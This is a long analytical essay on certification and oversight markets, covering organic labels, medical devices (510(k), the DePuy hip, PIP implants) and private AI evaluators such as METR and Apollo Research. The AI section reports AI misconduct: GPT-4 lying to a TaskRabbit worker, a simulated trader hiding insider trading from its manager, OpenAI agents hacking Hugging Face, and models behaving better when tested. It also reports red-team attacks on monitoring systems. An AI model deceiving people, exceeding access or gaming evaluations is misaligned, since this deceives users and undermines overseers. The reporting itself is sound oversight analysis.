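Certifiers still compete for the farms they inspect. *Voluntary standards, certification, and accreditation in the global organic agriculture field* (Fouilleux and Loconto, 2016) describes certification and accreditation as markets for services on top of the market for food. The federal rule stopped certifiers from competing by offering weaker written standards, but they could still attract clients by inspecting less carefully. The 2024 rule limits this by specifying some of the inspection work.

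### Vegetables without soil

Many large greenhouses grow tomatoes and berries hydroponically, in water or containers with dissolved nutrients. The early organic movement centered on soil, as the Soil Association's name suggests. In 2017 USDA's advisory board rejected, by 8 votes to 7, a proposal to bar hydroponic crops from organic certification. *The Soil Question Organic Still Hasn't Answered* (2026), from the advocate's newsletter Organic Insider, reports that the board has not returned to the question and argues that certifying these crops violates the 1990 Act. In September 2022 a three-judge federal panel upheld USDA's authority to certify hydroponic growers, according to Growing Produce's *Organic Certification Archives*.

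The charge of dilution is stronger here than in the dispute over synthetic ingredients, because the change affects something the pioneers cared about from the beginning. Government control alone does not explain the change, since the EU also took over the definition of organic food and its rules generally require crops to grow in living soil. *Market Mediators and the Trade-offs of Legitimacy Seeking* (2019) argues that pioneers who enforce a strict identity keep their market coherent but small, while those who seek wider acceptance attract newcomers who can blur what the category means. American organic sales grew from $3.5 billion in 1996 to $76.6 billion in 2025, according to Organic Trade Association figures in GreenMoney's *Organic Outpaces the Market*, and a market of that size would have drawn in large greenhouse companies whoever wrote the rules.

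Farmers who disagreed with the 2017 vote started the Real Organic Project, whose label accepts only crops grown in soil and animals that live on pasture. According to the Real Organic Project's *Who We Are*, its boards include more than 20 current or former members of USDA's advisory board. The project also says that USDA sent notices of non-compliance to some certifiers that refused to certify hydroponic farms. The project is a party to the dispute, but if its account is correct, certifiers can no longer apply their own definition of organic even by turning a client away.

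The new label supplements the federal one. Its founders could not take control of the word "organic" from USDA, so they added "Real" in front of it. The Real Organic Project's *Certified Organic Farm* lists existing organic certification as the first condition for applying. The project charges farmers nothing and reinspects them every five years, which is practical partly because federally accredited certifiers already visit them every year. It has certified about 1,100 farms, equal to roughly 6 percent of the 17,445 certified organic farms that USDA counted in 2021.

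### Why forest and fish labels stayed private

Private labels for other products multiplied in the 1990s and closely resembled one another. In *World Politics and Organizational Fields*, Dingwerth and Pattberg (2009) compared 13 organizations that write sustainability rules across borders, including IFOAM, the Forest Stewardship Council and the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fish. Eleven had a moderate or strong body for affected groups, and ten held public consultations or something similar. These bodies and consultations take money and staff time, and they limit what the founders can do.

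Efficiency might explain some of the resemblance, since consultation brings in useful information. But Dingwerth and Pattberg think the organizations became alike mainly because they dealt with one another and came to share ideas about how a rule-maker should behave. Some of the copying was deliberate, as when the food company Unilever and the conservation group WWF modeled the Marine Stewardship Council on the Forest Stewardship Council.

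The sample included only organizations whose rules had at least some effect, so we cannot tell from it whether groups that skipped the consultations failed more often. Dingwerth and Pattberg also relied on each organization's own website to judge how much it emphasized open procedure. A newcomer can copy a council and a comment period much more easily than careful inspections, so a familiar structure is weak evidence of a good standard.

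Governments did not take over the forest and fish labels as they took over organic labeling. One likely reason is that the private councils own their logos and set the terms for using them. Nobody owned the word "organic", so CCOF could withdraw its seal from a farm but could not stop the farmer from using the word, which is why the pioneers needed a law. Demeter has owned its name since 1928 and still decides what a Demeter farm must do, although an American farm that also wants to call its crops organic needs a certificate under USDA's rules.

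## Medical devices: old products and established certifiers as the yardstick

Patients cannot easily judge the quality of a hip implant, and surgeons cannot easily remove a bad one. Governments therefore control which medical devices reach hospitals. When American and European lawmakers began to do so, thousands of devices were already in use, and nobody could examine them all at once. The US Congress made the products on sale in 1976 the yardstick for later ones, which locked in the content of the standard. European countries locked in organizations instead, by leaving the judgment to private certifiers, several of which were long-established testing companies.

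### How a new device borrows the standing of an old one

Until 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally did not review medical devices before they went on sale. That year, the Medical Device Amendments sorted devices into three classes by risk. Toothbrushes are in class I, and infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's veins, are in class II. Class III is for devices that sustain life or could do serious harm. Congress intended makers of class III devices to seek premarket approval, which normally means giving the FDA clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

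Devices already on sale could stay on the market, but a company that launched a nearly identical pump in 1977 would have faced tests that its competitors had avoided. Section 510(k) of the federal food and drug law prevented this by letting the newcomer compare its product with an existing one. The procedure, described in detail in the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), works roughly as follows.

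1. The manufacturer picks an earlier device, called the predicate, and notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling.
2. The FDA checks that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
3. The FDA compares the materials, design, energy source and other features of the two. If nothing significant has changed, the new device passes as "substantially equivalent".
4. If something has changed, the manufacturer has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions. The FDA may ask for clinical data, though it usually does not.
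5. A device that passes joins the predicate's class, and the next manufacturer may use it as a predicate.

Few devices fail at the fourth step. Of the class II and III submissions the FDA ruled on in fiscal years 2005 to 2007, about 15 percent had new technological features, and the FDA found 99.5 percent of those equivalent. That figure leaves out weak submissions that manufacturers withdrew before the FDA ruled.

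The FDA and the Supreme Court agree that a clearance shows only that a new device is as safe and effective as its predicate, so the clearance's value as evidence depends on whether anyone ever tested the predicate. Nobody had tested the oldest devices. Advisory panels considered each type's risks when the FDA sorted device types into classes, but neither the panels nor the FDA assessed individual products.

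The chains of comparison can be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations, and one had 165. The true numbers are higher because many older records do not identify the predicate.

Small differences can add up over a long chain of predicates. Suppose a mesh injures 10 patients in 1,000 and reviewers cannot detect an increase of 5 percent from one device to the next. After seven generations the rate could reach 10 × 1.05⁷, or about 14 in 1,000, although no reviewer had cleared a device noticeably worse than its predicate. The rate may well fall, since devices often improve from one version to the next, but a reviewer who looks only at the latest predicate would not learn whether it had risen or fallen over the chain.

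### The 95 ancestors of a hip implant

In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip socket that holds a metal ball, without a clinical study. Hips of this kind were in class III, but the 1976 law let older types of class III device use the 510(k) route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required full approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for finishing this work, but 19 types were still unresolved at the end of 2012. The temporary route had become the normal one for hips much earlier. *Improving the Postmarket Surveillance of Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices* counts 701 hip devices that came to market through 510(k) between 1976 and 1995, compared with 34 that had full approval.

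According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), each feature of the hip in DePuy's application resembled one in some earlier device, but no earlier device had all of them. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used the FDA's database and freedom-of-information requests to trace the cup's predicates, their predicates, and so on. The search found 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 other socket components.

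The long series of small comparisons ended at the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, three metal hips sold before 1976. Their makers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations far more often than with other hips. DePuy had therefore shown that its cup was equivalent to designs that had failed.

The FDA could reject a predicate only if the agency or a court had ordered it off the market, so a bad product that its manufacturer withdrew voluntarily could still serve as one. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3 percent of devices rely on a predicate that its maker had recalled.

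In September 2008, two months after the clearance, Australia's national registry of joint replacements reported that patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery at a high rate. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent needed it within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the cup in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and worldwide in 2010.

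A clinical trial could have caught the problem. If 100 patients had received the ASR XL and another 100 an ordinary hip, about 13 in the first group and 3 in the second would have needed repeat surgery within five years, and a trial of that size would have had a good chance of detecting the difference. But few manufacturers would wait five years. Registries are quicker because they pool thousands of patients, and Ardaugh and colleagues say the Australian data showed the high rate after nine months. The five-year figure from England and Wales also implies that surgeons there had used the cup since about 2005. Some of the evidence against it therefore existed before the American clearance, but clearance did not require anyone to look for it.

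### The 2011 verdict

The FDA had by then asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, whether the 510(k) route protected patients and promoted innovation. In 2011 the institute's committee concluded that, with some exceptions, the route was not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that no reform could change this as long as devices were judged by their equivalence to earlier ones. It advised the FDA against spending more money on repairing the route and called for a replacement.

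The committee complained that nobody had good enough data to tell whether cleared devices were dangerous. It saw no public-health crisis and thought that years of use in hospitals gave some reason for confidence in the older products. It also could not determine whether the route helped or hindered innovation.

The FDA replied that it was open to improving the route but did not want to eliminate it. AdvaMed, the main trade association for device makers, dismissed the report. Defenders of 510(k) pointed out that few cleared devices had been subject to the most serious kind of recall, and many manufacturers thought the process was already too slow and unpredictable. The defenders have a reasonable case for simple products. If doctors have used one type of infusion pump for twenty years, a clinical trial of a slightly different pump would cost a great deal and probably reveal little. Their case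 is weaker for DePuy's hip implant, because its cup combined features that nobody had used together.

The committee also undermined its own recommendation by admitting that it lacked the information to design a replacement for the law it had severely criticized, so Congress had no alternative to vote on.

### Counting the recalls

Both sides cited recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, summarizes a study by Zuckerman and colleagues of the 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA placed in its most serious category. Eighty of them, or 71 percent, involved devices cleared through 510(k). That share is less damning given how many devices took each route, so the table compares the recalls with the committee's estimate of how devices enter the market.

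| Route | Share of devices entering the market | Most serious recalls, 2005–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from review | 67% | 8 |
| 510(k) clearance | About a third | 80 |
| Full approval | 1% | 21 |
| Other | 1% | 4 |

Cleared devices had about 2.4 serious recalls for each percentage point of the market, and fully approved devices had 21. The calculation is crude because recalls affect devices of all ages, while the market shares cover only new devices. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) avoids that problem. It examined 28,556 devices and found that 97 percent of the recalled ones had come through 510(k). But a fully approved device was 2.7 times as likely as a cleared one to be recalled at any given time, and 7.3 times as likely to face a high-risk recall.

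This doesn't show that full approval makes devices less safe. The devices that need it, such as heart valves, are the ones most likely to kill a patient when they fail, so they would have more serious recalls even if the FDA reviewed them perfectly. A fair comparison would follow similar devices through both routes, which neither study does. The most worrying figure is probably that 13 of the 80 recalled devices were in class III yet had not gone through full approval.

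Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Implant, 58 mm* (2010) records that the agency placed a recall of one ASR cup in its middle category, so Zuckerman's study would have left it out even if it had happened within the study's years.

### Repairs to the 510(k) route

A 2012 law made it easier for the FDA to settle the status of the remaining class III types, and in 2016 the agency began to require full approval for metal-on-metal total hips, which surgeons had largely stopped using by then. In 2018 the FDA reported that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old and said it wanted manufacturers to use newer ones. The next year it opened an optional route for some well-understood devices, which lets manufacturers meet published performance criteria instead of comparing their product with a particular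 predicate. In 2023 it drafted advice on choosing predicates without known safety problems.

These changes are useful, but most are voluntary, and Congress has not replaced equivalence as the legal test. The history of class II explains why it is hard to replace. In the 1976 law, Congress expected the FDA to write a performance standard for each type of class II device, and new products were to meet that standard as well as show equivalence. The agency never wrote standards for the vast majority of types, partly because it lacked the staff and money, so reviews came to rely almost entirely on comparison with an older product. To replace that comparison now, the FDA would have to write the missing standards while thousands of new devices arrive every year.

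### Europe's private certifiers

The European system relied on certifiers rather than a list of old products. Under a 1993 directive, the manufacturer of a moderate- or high-risk device hired a notified body, a private organization that a member state had designated to assess devices. If the body was satisfied, it issued a certificate, and the manufacturer could put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the European Union.

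Manufacturers chose the certification body and paid its fees, an arrangement that also made credit ratings suspect. Each EU member state supervised its own bodies, but their certificates were valid across the EU, so a patient in Portugal depended on how strictly Slovak officials supervised theirs. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a metal hip implant with the same faults as DePuy's and found a Slovak body willing to approve it.

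### What the certifier checked at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French breast implant maker. Its certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that began by inspecting steam boilers in the nineteenth century. *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality management system and its design dossier. The dossier described an implant filled with medical-grade silicone gel, but from 2001 PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel that no regulator had approved for use in the body.

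TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It checked PIP's description of its product and its procedures, but did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records. The description was false, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors.

French inspectors discovered the industrial gel in 2010. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* says that up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries had received the implants, which ruptured more often than other implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. More than 16,000 women had their implants removed, according to AFP's *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), although health officials in several countries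 said the gel was not toxic and probably did not raise the risk of breast cancer.

As with organic grain, comparing purchases with output could have exposed the fraud, and an auditor with PIP's purchase records could have made the comparison in an afternoon.

### More than ten years in court

Courts disagreed for more than a decade about whether TÜV Rheinland should have done more. In November 2013 a court in Toulon held it liable and ordered it to compensate distributors and, according to RAPS, about 1,700 women. An appeal court cleared the company in July 2015, so the women technically had to repay the money. Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants* reports that another Toulon ruling in 2017 awarded €3,000 each to 20,000 claimants. France's highest civil court reopened the earlier case in 2018.

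German courts consistently sided with the certifier. One German patient's case reached the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to do everything necessary to find out. The court left liability to national law. Taylor Wessing (2017) questioned whether the ruling had increased uncertainty, since liability rules differ between countries.

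Under the ruling, much depends on warning signs, and a certifier that never checks a manufacturer's accounts will see few of them. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports a court's finding that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed one such sign, a mismatch from 2002 onward between PIP's gel orders and the number of implants it produced. The court awarded more than €10 million to 605 of the 1,319 plaintiffs, an average of about €16,500 each. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer recommended an appeal. Four months earlier, a court in Darmstadt had dismissed the last German claim, according to TÜV Rheinland's own statement, published by EuropaWire (2023).

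TÜV Rheinland argues that PIP alone was responsible and that the law did not require certifiers to look for fraud. It is probably right about the law at the time. A certifier that did more than the law required would have had to charge more, and manufacturers could have switched to a cheaper competitor. That is a reason to change the rules for all certifiers at once, as the EU did in 2017.

### Every certifier applies again

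The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires certifiers to make unannounced factory visits at least once every five years and to test samples taken there. For the riskiest devices, they must also, where appropriate, compare the quantity of materials with the quantity of finished products. These rules correspond closely to the failures at PIP.

The regulation also ended every existing designation. Bodies that wanted to continue had to reapply, and each was examined by its own national authority and a team that included experts from the European Commission and other member states. The British Standards Institution, whose security code became ISO 27001, was the first to qualify, in January 2019, nearly two years after the regulation passed. Despite the PIP scandal, TÜV Rheinland qualified later that year, before most of its competitors. It had the trained assessors that the new system needed.

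Between 50 and 60 bodies were working under the old rules shortly before the change. When the regulation took full effect in May 2021, 20 had qualified under it. The Commission counted 36 in late 2022, and by 2025 there were about 50. The fall does not show how many bodies were incompetent, because some of the missing ones had merged or given up device work, and Brexit removed the British ones.

Manufacturers needed these bodies more than ever, because even a product that had been on sale for twenty years needed a new certificate under the regulation's stricter rules, whereas the American law of 1976 had let such products stay on the market. As of 2022, about 22,800 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. By October 2022 the notified bodies had issued 1,990 new ones, an average of at most about 117 a month since the regulation took effect. Replacing the rest on time would have required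 almost 1,100 a month, roughly nine times as many. Some manufacturers planned to drop products or combine several on one certificate, which narrowed the gap but could not plausibly have closed it.

In 2023 the EU conditionally postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules* attributes the trouble to strict requirements for existing devices, certifiers' limited capacity and poor preparation by manufacturers. Nobody has measured how much each contributed. The re-designation made the shortage worse, since certifiers awaiting approval could not issue new certificates and assessors take years to train.

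A government can therefore re-examine established certifiers and tighten the rules for all of them, but it should expect fewer to be working in the meantime. The EU made this harder by raising the standard for products at the same time and assuming in its timetable that certifiers would qualify quickly. It could have waited until enough certifiers had qualified before setting dates for manufacturers. The shortage also weakens supervision, because suspending a poor certifier lengthens the queue at the others.

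### The proposal to loosen the rules

An official evaluation found that the 2017 rules had made devices safer but had also caused high costs and delays for patients. The European Commission proposed changes on December 16, 2025. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes them in detail because they would also apply in Northern Ireland. Certificates now last at most five years. Under the proposal, most would not expire, and certifiers would instead carry out periodic reviews based on risk and could still suspend or withdraw a certificate. Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report less serious incidents, and some products, including certain software, would move to a lower risk class.

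The proposal would also make it easier for manufacturers to rely on clinical data from an equivalent device. That would bring Europe a little closer to the American approach, although a certifier would still have to judge the device's own safety and performance. Comparing a device with a well-studied product is a sensible way to save money, but DePuy's cup shows that the data behind the older product matter more than how similar the two devices are.

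The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on December 3, 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version largely keeps the Commission's text. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, the trade association of the German TÜV companies, warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn fees from those checks, but the warning has some substance. When a certificate expires, the manufacturer has to return to its certifier and prove its case again. If certificates don't expire, the certifier has to decide on its own to reopen a file, usually against the wishes of the client that pays for the review.

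## Private AI evaluators: METR, Apollo Research and others

METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and a few other organizations became the outside evaluators of advanced AI because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, chose to give them access, and because few other people knew how to do the work. No government designated them, whereas TÜV Rheinland could certify breast implants because a government had designated it to assess medical devices. Most of the AI evaluators are less than five years old. By November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let some of them work inside the company.

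AI evaluators may give a model a task, such as breaking into a test network, and record how far it gets. They may try to get around the safeguards that stop it from helping someone build a biological weapon. They may also read the developer's case that a model is safe and look for weaknesses in it. Outsiders can do some of this testing on a product that anyone can buy, but they need the developer's permission to access an unreleased model, its raw reasoning or the company's confidential documents.

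### How each one got started

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes, who led the team, and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI. OpenAI gave the team access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The team tested whether the model could gather money and computing power, copy itself to another machine and avoid shutdown, and found that it could not reliably do so. In one exercise, the model persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by falsely claiming to have a vision impairment.

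The test was clearly limited because the team could not train the model further for these tasks and never had the final version. But OpenAI described the work in the report it published with GPT-4, and the CAPTCHA story spread widely. In late 2023 the team became an independent nonprofit called METR. It is now known for its time-horizon measure, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and for refusing money from the companies it evaluates.

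Apollo Research started in May 2023 with a narrower subject, models that deceive the people using them. The BBC and Bloomberg covered the demonstration it prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November (Apollo Research, 2024). GPT-4 played a stock trader in a simulation, traded on an inside tip while under pressure to make money, and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. Apollo published a paper on the demonstration, so other researchers could examine the setup.

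Transluce, a nonprofit that started in 2024, became known for open tools, including Docent, which analyzes the behavior of AI agents. SecureBio brought biology expertise that AI companies lacked, and helped write a 2025 test of practical virology on which a leading model outscored most of the specialists who took it. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a venture-funded security company that has tested models' hacking skills for several frontier developers. It makes its money from such work, so its credibility depends on its technical skill and its clients' reputations, whereas METR's depends partly on having no clients.

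The work also moved from testing models toward checking companies. METR lists reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk from October 2025 and March 2026. It also lists an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research. METR published its original review and a version updated for changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see what changed after the outside review, which was not usually possible with Orange Book or Common Criteria evaluations.

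For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

METR's staff have warned people against reading too much into such access. They have said they don't have an official oversight role at every lab and don't want to discourage competitors. They also thought the labs' willingness to share information limited the work more than METR's capacity did.

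### AEF-1, the evaluators' own rulebook

Companies and evaluators negotiated each evaluation privately, and outsiders rarely saw the terms. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. By late 2026 the Forum had twelve members, including METR, the standards group Guidelight and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organization.

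AEF-1 covers the evaluator's independence, its access and its openness about how it worked. Evaluators fill in a checklist and publish it with their results. The main provisions on independence and disclosure are these:

- The company that provides the AI system must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator.
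- The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.
- The evaluator must publish and follow a policy for reporting the vulnerabilities it discovers.

Transluce wrote its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to meet the last of these. Under the policy, it gives developers advance notice of security flaws that criminals could exploit. It separately handles most problems with a model's behavior, such as bad advice to vulnerable users.

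AEF-1 mainly requires evaluators to disclose their staff's conflicts of interest, so it is weaker on recusal than the rules for some medical panels. American heart associations, for example, let an expert with ties to an affected company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendation.

Most adopters of AEF-1 so far have been evaluators. The Forum cites Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early users. Like the sustainability labels' 2004 code, AEF-1 could help its founders distinguish themselves from newcomers, although any newcomer can fill in its checklist without the Forum's permission.

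### The four AI Assurance Levels

AEF-1 sets a minimum for any evaluation, but it doesn't establish how much confidence a particular one deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed a scale for that purpose in January 2026. Miles Brundage, formerly a senior policy official at OpenAI, had co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that aims to make outside auditing "effective and universal" (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*).

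| Level | What auditors can check | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
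| AAL-3 | The company's systems and processes, with still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The Decoder reports that AAL-4 is meant to be "treaty-grade", strong enough for governments to base an international agreement on it.

Like the assurance levels of the Common Criteria, these levels describe how thorough an audit was, so a company could undergo an AAL-2 audit and receive a terrible report. The scale also shares a weakness with the Orange Book, which defined top classes that almost no product reached. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, and they want governments, companies and donors to fund research that would make the upper two levels possible.

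They also propose stricter safeguards than AEF-1. Auditors would observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from an AI company, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when the conditions behind them changed, because a finding about an AI system can go out of date within days.

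Six of the 48 authors worked for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so some of the people who would be audited under this plan helped write it. The paper notes that being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. METR's investigators also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

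METR's refusal of lab funding therefore has an exception for computing. The inquiry used up the credits, so they did not enrich anyone at METR, and few nonprofits could easily have paid for them. AVERI, for comparison, had raised $7.5 million in total by its launch. But the credits were still a favor that OpenAI could have refused. The choice of model raises a separate concern, because a model might miss the same things in related models' behavior that it would miss in its own, though nobody has shown that this happened.

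The Hugging Face incident strengthened the case for evaluators working inside the companies. Outside evaluators had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. A developer's staff may use a model for months before the public does, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

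### The embedded-assessor agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The signatories asked for independent evaluators, several organizations with differing views at each company, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the same access as highly privileged staff.

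OpenAI published its own terms on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. Software researchers have long given companies such a delay, which can protect users but also lets the company announce the repair along with the fault.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received employee-like access, and Anthropic compared their role to that of bank examiners who work on a bank's premises. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models) as assessors. The table compares the letter's requests with the terms of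 two of these agreements.

| Issue | The Forum's letter | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff doing similar risk work | "Employee-like", for six people | A handful of models for six weeks, and OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Evaluator has full editorial control | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control but may publish nothing on internal-only models |
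| Redaction | Time-limited, and only for listed interests such as security and privacy | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | METR takes no lab funding | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |

The terms at OpenAI clearly constrain the company less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so the right to request redactions could cover most of a report. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models applies to the models for which Apollo's argument for embedding is strongest.

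Transluce did obtain some protection. It may report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research obtained a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the company's controls during training, testing and internal use.

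NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot program as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of partners and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to run the program. OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under a White House agreement and did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic also gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights than it gives METR.

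### Ties to the companies

The letter's signatories want evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", and critics doubt that the Forum's members are. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the inquiry ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR.

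The most detailed criticism, researcher Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that AEF-1's question about employment is far too narrow because it covers only people who work for both sides at the same time. It misses someone who left the company last month, finished a consulting job there or is discussing a job offer. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier years as well, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asks about the previous 48 months.

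He gives three examples. One evaluator in a November 2026 METR assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not show that he had worked there. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing Anthropic's main competitor. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the assessment because of the investment alone.

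These examples show that AEF-1's employment question is inadequate, but not that anyone softened a finding. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is METR's own disclosure page, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. The Forum could close the gap with a look-back period and a rule on job negotiations, and could adapt both from existing work. A month after AEF-1 appeared, Brundage and colleagues proposed cooling-off periods, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors have a section on them.

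Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials say AI research has always been a small field and that people from the labs are well suited to judge what models can do. People from the labs do have the relevant skills. The medical-device certifiers also needed assessors who understood implants, and many such people had worked for manufacturers. The need for these skills is a good reason to hire former lab employees, but not to let them evaluate a recent employer.

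### Effective altruism and a shared outlook

Critics also object to the evaluators' beliefs. Many evaluators have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its donors have spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's members grew with this money and share board members and staff.

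Rajiv Dattani's career shows how small the field is. He was METR's chief operating officer and sits on its board, and he was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, which helps fund AVERI, and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. None of this is secret or improper, but a company seeking a second opinion on METR's work would have trouble finding an American nonprofit in the field with no connection to it.

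Ties to effective altruism and ties to the labs would tend to bias an evaluator in opposite directions. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity might exaggerate a danger, while someone hoping for a job at OpenAI might play it down. The two biases do not reliably cancel out, and a reader of an evaluation report cannot tell which was stronger.

A shared outlook probably matters most in deciding what to test. The Orange Book's focus on military secrecy, for example, made it of little use to banks. Similarly, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that current plans for AI concentrate on catastrophic risks from the model itself. They think these plans neglect ordinary harms, such as those that can arise when an employer uses an AI system to screen job applicants. They also warn of "industry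 and ideological capture".

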